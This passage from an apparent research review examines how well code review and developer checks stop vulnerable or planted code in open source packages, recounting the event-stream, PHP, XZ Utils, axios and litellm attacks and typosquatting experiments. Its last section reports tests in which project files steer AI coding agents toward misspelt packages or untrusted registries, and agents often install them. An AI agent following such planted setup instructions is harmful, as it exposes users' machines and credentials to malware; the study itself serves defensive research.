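Careful projects may differ from careless ones in many ways besides code review, so Thompson also looked for projects that had abruptly begun to review more of their code. He found 102 in which the share of reviewed changes rose from under a quarter to between half and three-quarters, and 42 in which it rose above three-quarters. He compared them with 1,576 projects that kept reviewing little. This comes closer to showing cause and effect, although the projects chose whether to change.

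The results were mixed. Among projects that had 50 security bugs before, those that adopted a moderate amount of review went on to have about 21, compared with 34 for those that did not. But among projects with only 10 earlier bugs, those that adopted review went on to have about 13, compared with 9 for the others. In Thompson's model, review appears beneficial only for projects with at least about 29 earlier bugs, and the average project had fewer than 15. Review had no significant effect on security in the 42 projects that reviewed the most, which is not surprising for so small a group.

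Thompson counted reported bugs, and a project that becomes more active or more organised will probably receive more reports. This is a more plausible explanation than code review introducing vulnerabilities. He also notes that some of the comparison projects may have been becoming less active, which would make them look safer than they were. These problems make his results weak evidence against review, and they also weaken the evidence that review helped the most troubled projects.

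### What happens after a reviewer objects

Finding a vulnerability is of little use if the project merges the code anyway. In OpenSSL and PHP, Charoenwet and colleagues found that code authors tried to fix the problem immediately in only 39% to 41% of the cases where a reviewer raised a concern about a weakness. In another 30% to 36%, participants acknowledged the concern but didn't change the code during that review. Sometimes they agreed to fix it in a separate change or could not agree on a solution. Many of the remaining concerns proved unfounded during the discussion.

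In 6% to 9% of cases, somebody merged the change while discussion of the security concern was still unresolved. Some of these changes may have been safe, since the reviewer may have been wrong. The experiments could not measure how often this happens because they stopped once the reviewer had identified the flaw. A project can prevent such merges with its existing reviewers by refusing to merge a change until someone has settled every security concern.

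### How long missed flaws remain

A vulnerability that passes review may stay in the code for years. Heartbleed was in released versions of OpenSSL for about two years before researchers disclosed it. Anyone could read the code during that time, but later readers had less reason to examine those lines than the original reviewer did. A reviewer has to decide whether to accept a small change, while someone who opens the finished program sees thousands of lines with nothing to indicate which are new.

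Time does seem to help. Thompson cites research by Ozment and Schechter on OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. As the project aged, people reported fewer of the vulnerabilities that had been there from the beginning. Raymond would predict this if users and developers were running out of old flaws to find, although reports would also decline if people lost interest in the old code. Meanwhile, developers kept adding code, and people kept finding vulnerabilities in it. A mature package that still changes often is therefore not necessarily safer than a young one.

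### Where review can be relied on

Review probably prevents many accidental vulnerabilities that a person can recognise from a few lines, especially when the change is small and the reviewer is looking for security problems. It protects much less well against flaws that arise from the interaction of distant parts of a program, and extra reviewers may not help much unless one of them has relevant experience. A project could improve its chances of catching vulnerabilities with little effort by asking reviewers to consider security every time, but no experiment has yet shown whether they would stay attentive after many reminders.

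Imtiaz and Williams found that many packages do not get even basic review, and their count could not show whether reviewers of the other packages had considered security. Companies that review their own software carefully do not necessarily make up for this. In Braz and Bacchelli's survey, eight practitioners named third-party libraries as an obstacle because the library's code is often not part of the project they are reviewing. When a developer adds a dependency, the reviewer may see one new line with its name and version number, but none of its code.

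## Whether review stops deliberately planted code

Reviewers can catch malicious code only if they see it. Attackers have good reason to avoid review, and they could do so in many popular packages, because much of the code reaches users without any sign that a second person looked at it.

### How much of a release gets reviewed

Imtiaz and Williams wrote a tool, Depdive, that compares one version of a package with the next and works out whether anyone reviewed the difference. It has five steps:

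1. It downloads both versions from the registry, since those are the files users receive, and finds the package's source repository on GitHub.
2. It looks in the repository for a tag for each version. A tag is a label that maintainers attach to the exact state of the code from which they built a release.
3. It sets aside every file and every changed line in the new version that has no counterpart in the repository.
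4. It traces each remaining changed line to the commit that added or removed it. A commit is a recorded set of changes with a named author.
5. It searches for evidence that a second person handled the commit. Any of four kinds will do: a formal review on GitHub, a merge by someone other than the person who proposed the change, a committer who is not the author, or a record from an outside review tool.

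An update's code review coverage is the share of the lines traced in step 4 that pass step 5.

Suppose an update changes 400 lines. The tool cannot trace 40 of them, and it finds review by a second person for 270 of the other 360. Measured coverage is 270 ÷ 360, or 75%, but users receive all 400 lines, and the tool found review for only 67.5% of those. If a build process generated the 40 untraceable lines from reviewed code, we could fairly count them too, which gives 310 of 400, or 77.5%. If an attacker inserted them just before the upload, nobody reading the repository could have seen them. The tool can't distinguish these cases, so Imtiaz and Williams report untraceable files separately.

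The study's sample of the most downloaded packages in npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems (the registry for the Ruby language) contained 33,895 updates, all released by the end of 2021. The tool could analyse 24,944 of them. Most of the failures occurred because repositories lacked the necessary tags.

Overall, 20.1% of these updates contained files absent from the repository. The share was about 34% for npm and PyPI but only 2% for crates.io. Most of the files look harmless. In npm, 89% were JavaScript files that a build process may have generated, and in PyPI nearly half were machine-generated files that accompany compiled code. About half of the packages with such files had them in only some of their updates, so even the sudden appearance of one is a weak sign of an attack.

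Review covered every traceable line in 11.0% of updates, some lines in 52.5% and none in 36.5%. In 9.0% of packages, every update had full coverage, and many of these packages came from large organisations such as Google and Amazon's cloud business. Another 29.7% of packages had no coverage in any update.

npm did worst, with five fully reviewed packages out of 918, compared with 162 out of 780 on PyPI. The tool may exaggerate this gap. Many npm packages convert their source code into another form before publication, so it could trace only some of their files. But coverage was about as low in npm updates that contained no untraceable files, with a median of 6.1%.

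These figures are rough. About 40% of the commits counted as reviewed qualified because a second account had merged or recorded them, and people can merge code without reading it. But the tool also sometimes counted a commit as unreviewed when a maintainer had copied it from another branch, where somebody had already reviewed it.

Most updates had either very high or very low review coverage. Imtiaz and Williams suggest that small groups of maintainers review outsiders' contributions but not one another's. Such a practice makes sense against honest mistakes, but it lets an attacker avoid review by becoming a maintainer or stealing a maintainer's account.

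High review coverage is also less reassuring against attackers than against accidents, because an attacker can choose to put malicious code in the unreviewed lines. The backdoor that someone added to the programming language PHP in 2021 took 11 lines. If those were the only unreviewed lines in a 400-line update, coverage would still be 97%.

### Five attacks compared

Five attacks show how planted code has entered open source software and who found it. They targeted event-stream, PHP, litellm, XZ Utils (compression software that many Linux systems include) and axios (a JavaScript package for sending web requests).

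| Attack | How the code entered | Could a reviewer have seen it? | Who noticed, and by what sign | How long it was available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream (2018) | A new maintainer added a harmless dependency, which later turned malicious | Not in event-stream itself; partly, in the dependency's published files | A developer, from an unexpected warning message | 52 days |
| PHP (2021) | An attacker put it in the official repository under maintainers' names | Yes, all of it | Contributors reading recent changes | Under 12 hours, and never in a release |
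| XZ Utils (2024) | A maintainer hid it in test files and in the release archives | Only part of it, in unreadable form | A database developer, from slow logins and memory errors | 33 days |
| axios (2026) | An attacker published it from a maintainer's stolen account | Not before release | A monitoring tool and users | 2 hours 54 minutes |
| litellm (2026) | An attacker published it with stolen credentials | Not before release | An engineer, from a frozen laptop | 2 hours 32 minutes |

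Review can fail because a reviewer misses malicious code or because the code never goes through review. None of the five attacks is a clear case of a reviewer reading malicious code and approving it. The axios and litellm attackers bypassed the projects' reviewers completely. In event-stream and XZ Utils, the attacker was a maintainer who could accept their own changes. PHP is the only case in which other people read the complete malicious code during ordinary review, and they recognised it. The five attacks therefore show a lot about how attackers get around review, but very little about how often reviewers miss malicious code they read.

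### Code that bypassed the reviewers

The axios attackers spent about two weeks deceiving the project's lead maintainer. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes his account. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited him to a Slack workspace with what he presumes were fake staff profiles, and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, a message said something on his computer was out of date. The "update" he installed was malware that gave the attackers access to his machine and his npm credentials.

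On March 31, 2026, the attackers used the stolen credentials to publish a version of axios with a new dependency that ran malware during installation. Datadog Security Labs (2026), the research group of the software company Datadog, reports that the attack affected several components Datadog maintains. The project's automated process had published the previous version, but Datadog Security Labs notes that the attackers published this one directly from the stolen account. Reviewers therefore had no change to approve or refuse.

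The litellm attackers also published directly to the registry. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the project's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their build process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the scanner probably exposed the credentials. The maintainers checked the repository afterwards and found no malicious code in its main branch.

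Even requiring a second person to approve every change to the repository would not have stopped either attack. Depdive would not have given a clear warning about litellm 1.82.8, because the repository had no tag for that version and the analysis would have failed. Missing tags caused the same failure in 17% of the updates that Imtiaz and Williams selected.

A missing tag is a stronger warning sign in a project whose releases normally match its repository. After the attack, LiteLLM's maintainers compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the corresponding source code, and all 20 matched. A release without matching source code was therefore unusual for this project, and someone checking could have noticed it within minutes.

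These attacks were unusual in targeting established packages. PyPI notes that most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, often with names that imitate popular ones. In these new packages, the attacker is usually the only maintainer, so independent review before release is impossible. Attacks on established packages can also lead to more attacks, because malware that steals a developer's credentials may give the attackers access to that developer's packages.

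### When the attacker is a maintainer

Dominic Tarr, who created event-stream, owned 422 npm packages and had not released a new version of this one for about two years. In 2018 a user named right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr gave them permission to publish the package. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) reports that the new maintainer added a dependency, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time, on September 9, and that the malicious version of flatmap-stream came out on October 5. New installations of the affected event-stream release then fetched the malicious version automatically.

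npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) gives only the September date, which fits Cox's figure of two and a half months before discovery. By Snyk's dates, the malicious code was available for 52 days, from October 5 until npm removed it on November 26.

A reviewer who read the September change would have seen one new dependency with nothing wrong in it. To catch the attack, somebody would also have had to read the next version of that dependency. The malicious code took encrypted data from a file that looked like test data and tried to decrypt it using the description of whatever program had installed the package. Only the description of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app, worked. A careful reader might have noticed that the package was decrypting and running something, but would have struggled to find out what.

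The XZ Utils attacker was more patient. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first patch from a contributor named Jia Tan, which was harmless, to October 2021. In 2022, several people with no other trace online complained on the project's mailing list that its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand over control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and they built their first release in March 2023.

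In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor in two parts. The larger part was in binary test files, which are normal in a compression project and can't be read like source code. The trigger was in a build file that appeared only in the release archives, not in the repository. Collin, writing under his username Larhzu (2024), says the test files are harmless without the trigger.

A second reviewer would therefore probably have accepted the test files. To find the trigger, they would have had to examine the release archive and notice that one build file differed from the usual version. The file's presence would not have been suspicious in itself, because release archives often include build files that are absent from the repository.

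Imtiaz and Williams argue that checking that a second person was involved in every change can protect users against a single rogue maintainer. This check would have made the XZ attack harder, but it works only if two accounts belong to two people. In June 2023, somebody using the name Hans Jansen proposed a performance improvement to XZ. Collin revised it and Jia Tan merged it, so the change had several names attached to it. The backdoor later used the change to take control when a program started.

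The improvement contained no malicious code for Collin to find, and it may have been innocent. But Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the backdoored release. If Jansen and Jia Tan were the same person or worked together, they could have satisfied a two-person rule by approving each other's changes.

### When people did look

On March 28, 2021, the PHP attacker added a backdoor to the official repository, where other people could read it. They made the change under the name of PHP's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf, with a note that it fixed a typo. WeLiveSecurity (2021) reports that contributors noticed the change and one asked what it did. Another explained that it would run code from a web request if a certain part of the request started with "zerodium", the name of a company that buys software exploits.

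Nikita Popov, one of PHP's main maintainers, said the team had caught the change during routine review of code already in the repository. He removed it, but seven hours later the attacker restored it under Popov's name, and another maintainer removed it. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) reports that the backdoor was gone within 12 hours and never reached a release. The team at first suspected that someone had broken into its server, but later found that the attacker had logged in with passwords, possibly from a leaked database.

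This shows that review can stop planted code even after it has entered the repository, if someone reads it before the next release. But this was an easy case, because the backdoor "wasn't really trying to disguise itself", as PHP.Watch observes. PHP also had several people who followed its changes closely enough to question a supposed typo fix on a Sunday. A package with a single maintainer might have nobody to do that.

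On February 28, 2024, Jia Tan made a change to XZ Utils with a small error that disabled its use of Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can access. The repository lists Collin as the committer. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* says he probably missed the error, although someone may have forged the record. Of the five attacks, this is the closest to a case of a reviewer reading planted code and approving it, but the change was not part of the main backdoor.

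In early March, the backdoor began causing memory errors in Red Hat's versions of Linux. The errors were a clue, but the person best placed to explain them was the attacker, Jia Tan, who published a supposed fix unrelated to the real cause. The next day Jia Tan replaced the malicious test files, claiming that the new ones would be easier to reproduce, and released version 5.6.1. Debian adopted that version on March 27, one day before the backdoor was discovered.

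In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that they had sent a few deliberately flawed patches to Linux maintainers under false names, and argued that such patches could pass review. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board found that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch, and the researchers withdrew their paper after maintainers objected to being experimented on without consent. The study used too few patches to show whether review stops planted code, and results from Linux may not apply to smaller projects. Bex (2021), in *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, quotes Albert Veli as saying that Linux "is not the easiest way to introduce malicious commits".

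### How the attacks came to light

Apart from PHP's contributors, most of the people who discovered these attacks were not reviewing code. In three cases, they were investigating a side effect that the attacker presumably did not intend.

The event-stream malware used an outdated encryption function, which produced a warning. A developer, Jayden Seric, reported the warning on October 29, 2018, without knowing the cause. Another user suspected an attack on November 20, and npm removed the package six days later. By then people had downloaded it about 8 million times. Snyk thinks the malware would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning.

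Andres Freund was also not looking for an attack when he found the XZ backdoor. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he describes errors from a memory-checking tool as well as the slow remote logins. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of XZ, but later found that the problem came from the project itself. He notes that he is not a security researcher.

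An engineer discovered the litellm malware because it froze his laptop. According to FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), he asked Claude where to find the malicious file on GitHub, and Claude told him it wasn't there. He then downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI into an isolated environment to confirm he was blaming the right package, and found the file in it. The mismatch between PyPI and GitHub had been visible from the start, but he had no reason to look for it until his laptop froze.

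The axios attack is the exception. *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* describes an alert from a monitoring tool that Desimone had built three days earlier. He first thought the alert must be a false alarm because axios is so widely used, and he checked it several times. The security company Elastic (2026) formally warned the project at 01:50 UTC, about an hour and a half after the malicious release.

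Finding the malicious code did not guarantee that users could warn others. At around 01:00, axios users posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, and the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete them. Another person working on the project noticed, told the community about the deleted posts, and contacted npm. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

Something similar happened with litellm. FutureSearch reports that someone using the owner's account closed the public discussion of the attack as "not planned", and that hundreds of bots filled it with spam. An attacker who controls a maintainer's account can interfere with the most obvious place to report a problem, so users also need a way to reach the registry directly, such as the malware-reporting button PyPI introduced in 2024.

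LiteLLM says the attack on its Python package, litellm, lasted about 40 minutes, while PyPI says it lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes. The longer figure is more credible, because the engineer downloaded the malicious version at 11:58 UTC, 79 minutes after the attackers uploaded the first of their two releases. The same campaign hit telnyx, another Python package, whose malicious version was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

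The 2026 attacks lasted hours, while those on event-stream and XZ lasted weeks. Better monitoring may partly explain this, but the malware was also easier to notice. The axios and litellm code was written to act on almost any machine that installed it. The event-stream code did nothing unless someone was building Copay, and the XZ backdoor stayed inactive until the attacker sent hidden commands. An attack on a few chosen targets could still go unnoticed for weeks.

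### Attacks that leave no record

A list of known attacks leaves out most of those that review prevented. A maintainer may reject a patch containing a backdoor because it is badly written or seems unnecessary, without realising that it is malicious, so the attempt goes unreported. An attacker who expects careful review may not submit malicious code at all.

The effort that went into the known attacks is indirect evidence that review deters attackers. Jia Tan contributed to XZ for almost 28 months before adding the backdoor. They would have had less reason to contribute for so long if Collin had been willing to merge a stranger's code without looking at it. But they might have wanted to become a maintainer even if nobody had been reviewing contributions, because a maintainer could build the releases. This let Jia Tan put the trigger in an archive that no ordinary contributor could alter.

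The event-stream attacker needed far less time. The harmless version of flatmap-stream appeared on August 5, 2018, and right9ctrl was changing event-stream by September 4. Careful review of outsiders' work deters attackers much less if a project that needs help will make an outsider a maintainer within weeks.

Routine maintenance can also stop an attack without anyone knowing. The XZ backdoor could reach the remote login program on some versions of Linux only because another component, libsystemd, connected the two. On February 29, 2024, a developer proposed removing that connection as part of a wider effort to reduce dependencies, and the project accepted the change on March 5. The change would apparently have defeated the attack once Linux distributions adopted it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker knew about the proposal and hurried. If the change had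 come a year earlier, it would have closed this route, and people might never have learned that anyone had planned to use it.

The record is just as likely to omit cases where review failed. An attacker can plant a vulnerability instead of recognisable malware, and if someone finds it years later, it may look like an honest mistake. Nothing suggests that anyone deliberately planted the vulnerabilities that Paul and colleagues traced in Chromium OS, but tracing a flaw to the change that introduced it does not show whether it was deliberate.

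## What people check before installing a package

The person installing a package may still catch malicious code that the project's reviewers did not catch. They could read the code, consider whether to trust the people behind it, or notice something odd in the install command, such as a misspelt name. These checks take very different amounts of effort and catch different things. Reading the published files could have exposed the malware in litellm 1.82.8, but the package had the right name and a good reputation. Someone who types reqeusts instead of requests can catch the mistake by rereading the name, without reading any code.

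### Reading the code

The most detailed survey of these checks, *Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024), asked 285 Rust developers what they do before adding or updating a package. Only 24% said they always or often review the incoming code.

Twenty-nine respondents said reviewing every change is too hard because projects have so many dependencies and developers lack the time, tools and employer support. Thirty-two said the need for review depended on the project, and that a toy program did not justify the effort. Nine said nobody should expect volunteers to do this work without a support contract, and five thought bad code was too rare to be worth looking for.

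Forty-four others only skimmed an update for anything noteworthy, for example in its changelog, where the developers summarize what is new. A changelog may warn users that an update will break their program, but an attacker is unlikely to mention malware there. Another 28 took more care when adding a package than when updating one, but the event-stream and axios attacks both reached people through new versions of packages they already used.

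The figure for developers in general is probably no higher than 24%. Hamer and colleagues invited 1,995 people who had worked on popular Rust packages or their dependencies and had collaborated with at least five others. These developers know more about code review than most, and the 14.3% who replied may care more about it than those who did not. People also tend to overstate how often they do things they think they should do. Some respondents seem to have described how they review contributions to their own projects, where checking every line is more common.

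A developer with two or three dependencies might find it easier to read them all, but few projects have so few. *What's in a Package?* (Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues, 2024) cites an average of 44 dependencies for a Python project. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) calls developers' decisions about dependency changes "blind approvals".

Ladisa and colleagues asked 17 experts to rate the usefulness and cost of safeguards against attacks on open source software from 1 to 5. Manual review of source code had the highest average cost, at 4.8, and the experts rated its usefulness at 4.1. Developers also rated it the most expensive safeguard, at 4.4, although no more than 30 developers rated any one safeguard.

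The safeguards developers reported using most were removing dependencies they no longer needed, pinning exact versions, and scanning for known vulnerabilities, none of which requires reading a package's code.

A more recent survey of npm developers found a similar preference for automation. For *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development*, Peruma, Choy and colleagues (2026) invited 1,000 people who publish packages and received 75 usable responses. About 77% of respondents called security important or extremely important. Fifteen said they updated their dependencies or audited them for vulnerabilities monthly, the most common answer, but 14 said they never did.

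Fifty-three respondents used npm audit, a command that checks a project's dependencies against a list of published vulnerabilities, so even people who audit monthly may not be reading code. Lack of time was the most common obstacle to better security (49 people), and false alarms were the most common complaint about tools (35).

Fifty-one of these developers had stopped using a dependency because of security concerns, and 41 of them said one reason was that the package was abandoned or deprecated. Users can often tell that a package is abandoned without opening any of its files.

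All of these surveys used small samples and relied on self-reports. But the likely biases would all make developers look more careful than they are, so it is fairly safe to conclude that most developers rarely read the code of packages they install, and Cox's phrase "let's see what happens" seems to describe this kind of check accurately.

### Reputation as a substitute

Developers who don't read a package's code still use other information to choose it. In the Rust survey, 51% said that the reputation of a change's authors and reviewers always or often affects how carefully they review the change, and 26% said it rarely or never does. When respondents added other factors in their own words, they mentioned popularity most often.

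*Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (2023) summarises earlier work in which developers favoured popular, well-documented packages and valued community support. For *TrustSECO*, Jansen (2021) interviewed 12 practitioners at organisations including a bank, a news broadcaster and a defence ministry. The practitioners distinguished between reasons to use a package and reasons to trust it and, when judging trust, gave more weight to organisational factors than to technical ones.

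Relying on reputation is reasonable up to a point, because a package with many users has more people who might notice a problem. In the Rust survey, 32 respondents said they trusted the community and its tools to keep packages safe, though some worried that this trust was misplaced. If most users of a package rely on the same trust, its popularity is weak evidence that anyone has inspected it.

Developers may also know less about reputations than their answers suggest. Although 51% said the reputation of authors and reviewers affects their review, only 29% said they often look at who those people are. Some may be relying on a general impression of the project.

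Hamer and colleagues also showed each respondent the names of ten Rust contributors. In 12% of the cases where records showed that one had reviewed the other's code, the respondent had never heard of the contributor. The researchers then asked how carefully respondents would review changes from each of the ten. Of the 241 who answered for all ten, 148 gave the same answer for every contributor. Among the other 93, a contributor's standing in the Rust community, measured by their connections to other developers, explained only 6% of the variation in the answers.

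Reputation gives no protection when an attacker steals a trusted maintainer's account, as happened with axios. It can also help an attacker who earns it. Hamer and colleagues propose that registries give reputable contributors a badge, which they suggest could have helped against the XZ attack. Badges might have shown that the accounts pressing Lasse Collin to hand over control had no history. But Jia Tan had made real contributions for more than two years before adding the backdoor.

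Popularity is easier to fake than a record of contributions. GitHub users can give a project a star, which works as both a bookmark and a sign of approval, and some people sell stars in bulk. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether fake popularity attracts users. They randomly chose 100 of 622 new Python packages and had acquaintances give them stars. They also bought 50 stars each for 25 of the 100. They detected no effect on downloads over the following months.

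In a second experiment, researchers used a script to download each of 4,814 packages 100 times to inflate its download count. These packages did not later attract more downloads than 19,102 others that the researchers had left alone.

Shen and Sood suggest that developers may look at better evidence of quality, such as documentation and recent activity, or may discount stars because they know people can buy them. Or perhaps hardly anyone was considering these obscure packages. The experiments also cannot rule out an effect from thousands of stars, or from a campaign that keeps adding them. Shen and Sood cite He and colleagues, who found that most fake stars on GitHub promote disguised malware, so some attackers evidently think stars are worth buying.

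Developers might make better choices if they could see what a package can do without reading its code. Rahman, Paramitha and colleagues compared Java packages that do similar jobs by counting the functions each one calls to reach files, the network or other programs. Among packages that help connect the parts of a program, dagger called none of these functions and spring-context called 53. These calls show what malicious code in spring-context might reach, but they don't make the package dangerous. In a survey of 110 developers, 44.6% said they would consider such information when choosing a package. Only 1.4% of the people invited replied, though, and those who said they would consider the information might not do so in practice.

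### Noticing a wrong name

Attackers sometimes register a package under a name that resembles a popular one and wait for people to install it by mistake. This attack, called typosquatting, works because "package managers accept whatever name you type" (*typosquatting in package managers*, 2025).

Most developers know about attacks that use confusing package names but don't seem very worried about them. In the survey by Ladisa and colleagues, 70% of developers were aware of these attacks, but only a minority used tools that detect typos. Peruma and colleagues asked npm developers to rank eight threats, and typosquatting tied for last. Developers may believe they would notice a wrong name, or they may consider the other threats worse.

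For his bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher tested how often people install the wrong package. He uploaded more than 200 packages with misleading names to PyPI, npm and RubyGems. During installation, each package ran a harmless program that reported to a university server and warned users that they had probably chosen the wrong package. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, the program ran 45,334 times on 17,289 machines.

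Bagmar and Saraf describe this experiment as producing 45,334 installations in two weeks, which overstates both the number and the speed. *Typosquatting Package Managers* (2016) quotes Tschacher explaining that pip, Python's package manager, ran the setup file twice for each installation, so the number of machines is a better guide. Edge (2016), in *Typosquatting in package repositories*, reports that the experiment had two phases totalling about two months. Even with these corrections, each misleading name was installed on an average of about 80 machines.

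Most of the machines (15,221) had installed packages from PyPI. Edge reports that in 43% of cases the user had run the command with administrator rights, which would have let real malware take over the whole machine. Almost a decade later, an npm developer in the survey by Peruma and colleagues complained that many people still install packages with these rights.

Very few people visited the web page that the printed warning linked to. Help Net Security concludes that most users probably never noticed anything wrong. That is plausible, but some may have read the warning, corrected the name and seen no need to visit the page. About 10% of the internet addresses that Tschacher could identify belonged to Amazon's cloud service, where many installations are probably automatic, with nobody there to read the warning.

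Some of the errors came from users being wrong about what to install, rather than from typing mistakes. During the first phase, Tschacher's program also searched users' command histories for other names they had wrongly tried to install, and he registered some of these for the second phase. The histories included "scikit" for scikit-learn, and urllib2, which comes with Python and needs no installation. Pausing before pressing enter may help someone notice a mistyped name, but a person who thinks the package is called scikit will see nothing wrong with the command.

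People who install sklearn today probably mean to install scikit-learn. Python programs import scikit-learn as "sklearn", so it is natural to assume that the package has the same name.

Many people also never see the name of the package they are installing. Python projects often list their dependencies in a file called requirements.txt, and the install command mentions only that file, so checking the command won't reveal a wrong package name unless the user also opens the file. Bagmar and Saraf found tdqm, the imitation of tqdm, in more than 960 such files on GitHub. The count is rough and includes copies of the same project, but one person's mistake in a file can affect everyone who installs from it.

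An unfamiliar source may be as hard to notice as a wrong name. Python's package manager can fetch packages from an additional registry, and attackers can use this option to substitute their own packages. Bagmar and Saraf found the option in the setup instructions of more than 5,500 projects. Legitimate projects use it too, so a developer who has seen it many times has little reason to be suspicious.

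### The missing human baseline

Tschacher's experiment shows that thousands of people failed to notice a wrong name, but not how many noticed it, because anyone who spotted the mistake before pressing enter left no trace on his server. If people had entered his misleading names 20,000 times and 17,289 of those attempts had gone through, they would have caught about 14% of their mistakes. If the same number had gone through out of 200,000 attempts, they would have caught about 91%. His data are consistent with both rates, as are the download counts for sklearn.

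No controlled study has measured how often people catch a bad package at the moment of installation. Researchers could run one by asking developers to set up the projects with altered setup instructions that Bagmar and Saraf gave to agents, and counting how many developers stop before any harmful code runs.

Researchers studying what people check before installing a package would need to hide the purpose of the experiment. A hint about security would probably make participants look far more careful than they normally are, as it did with the code reviewers Braz and colleagues tested. The researchers would also need to separate package names that people type themselves from names they copy from instructions or install from a file without seeing, because a developer might catch most mistakes in typed names but hardly any in the others.

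For now, agents can be compared fairly with people on only some checks. An agent that installs a package without reading its code is doing what most developers do. But if an agent installs a package with a misspelt name in one run out of ten, nobody knows whether a person would do better.

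## How AI agents choose and install packages

Researchers have tested agents far more directly than they have tested people. They can give an agent a project whose instructions include a bad package, repeat the task many times from a clean start, and record what the agent installs each time.

### Bad packages in ordinary projects

In June 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of harness and model: three Claude models in Claude Code, two of those same models in Copilot CLI, three OpenAI models in Codex CLI, and Cursor, which picks a model automatically. Each agent received a small Python project and a request to read its files, install everything it needed and confirm that the program loaded. The request did not mention security.

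The researchers wrote twelve scenarios, one of them in two versions. In each, something in the project's files would lead the agent to a package that had the wrong name, came from an untrusted registry or had a known vulnerability. For each combination, they ran five of the scenarios 30 times, using ten different packages, and the others 10 times.

An agent got credit only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing the package. A warning afterwards did not count, because a package can run its code during installation. In the four scenarios that tested ten names each, agents tried to install the wrong package in 91 of 1,080 runs, and in 68 of those they corrected or reported the mistake afterwards. The attempts failed because nobody had registered the wrong names, and the failure may have alerted some agents. If an attacker had registered a malicious package under one of those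 names, the installation would have succeeded.

The table adds up the results for all nine combinations.

| Problem in the project | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the setup instructions | 268 of 270 |
| Misspelling in the project's dependency list | 270 of 270 |
| Plausible variant of a name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 |
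| Two files that disagree about a name | 90 of 90 |
| 377 misspelt names in one list | 44 of 90 |
| Error message that recommends an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |
| Extra registry that also offers a fake copy of a public package | 55 of 90 |
| Untrusted registry on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| Untrusted registry on the internet | 30 of 90 |
| Untrusted registry named only inside a dependency file | 25 of 90 |
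| Settings file that redirects installations to an untrusted registry | 30 of 90 |
| Version with a published vulnerability | 0 of 270 |

Agents almost always caught obviously misspelt package names, but they usually installed from untrusted registries. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that the models' training data contains many warnings about misspelt names, whereas installing from an additional registry is routine and rarely malicious. They did not test this explanation.

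Results differed widely between combinations of model and harness. In every run, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught every problem except the vulnerable versions. Cursor caught only 2 of 30 plausible variants of package names, such as "azurecore" for azure-core. More capable models were not always safer, since Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheapest Claude model in the test, caught more of these variants than the larger Sonnet 4.6 did in the same harness.

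Agents installed the vulnerable version in every run, although each flaw was public and a fixed version existed. Opus 4.8 named the flaw after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. In the other seven combinations of model and tool, the agent never mentioned it. The scoring rule is arguably too strict here, because a vulnerability causes no harm until someone exploits it. A developer who reads the late warning can still update the package before releasing the program, whereas a late warning about malware may come after the malware has stolen their passwords.

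The researchers repeated part of the experiment with npm and with Cargo, Rust's package manager, using three of the models. The results for untrusted registries were similar. Only Opus ever refused a package from one before installing it, and only when the registry was on the internet. On npm, Opus also caught a misspelt package name, while Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed the package.

These results are for products as they were in June 2026, and companies have since released newer models. Each registry attack also appeared in only one form, so a different web address or package might have produced different rates. In a few harmless projects, the agents installed the right packages and raised no false alarms, but this test was too small to give a good estimate of how often they would do so in varied work.

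### Changing only the harness

Bagmar and Saraf gave Opus 4.8 identical projects in Claude Code and Copilot CLI on the same machine. The model caught the untrusted registry in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 runs in Copilot CLI. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Neither Claude Code nor Copilot CLI was safer against every attack. When the untrusted registry was on the internet, Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI. With the settings file that redirected installations, Sonnet caught the problem in all 10 runs in Claude Code and none in Copilot CLI.

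Bagmar and Saraf attribute Opus's success in Claude Code to the pause before a command runs, which gives the model a chance to act on its doubts. They attribute Sonnet's success in Copilot CLI to the harness's standing instructions, which mention security. Both explanations are plausible, but changing the harness changes the pause, the instructions and the available tools together, so the experiment shows that the harness matters but not which part of it does. The runs were automated, so no one was there to read the command during the pause.

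Shan tested the approval step more directly, using two harnesses that differed only in whether they asked for approval before each command. She measured whether agents examined published evidence of where software came from, such as a signature or a provenance record (a signed statement of the source code and build process that produced a package). Agents rarely looked at this evidence with or without the approval step, and they never ran a command to verify it, even when she had supplied a signature from the wrong person. Checking this evidence is a different behaviour from noticing an untrusted registry, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but Shan's result makes it less likely that a pause for approval is enough by itself.

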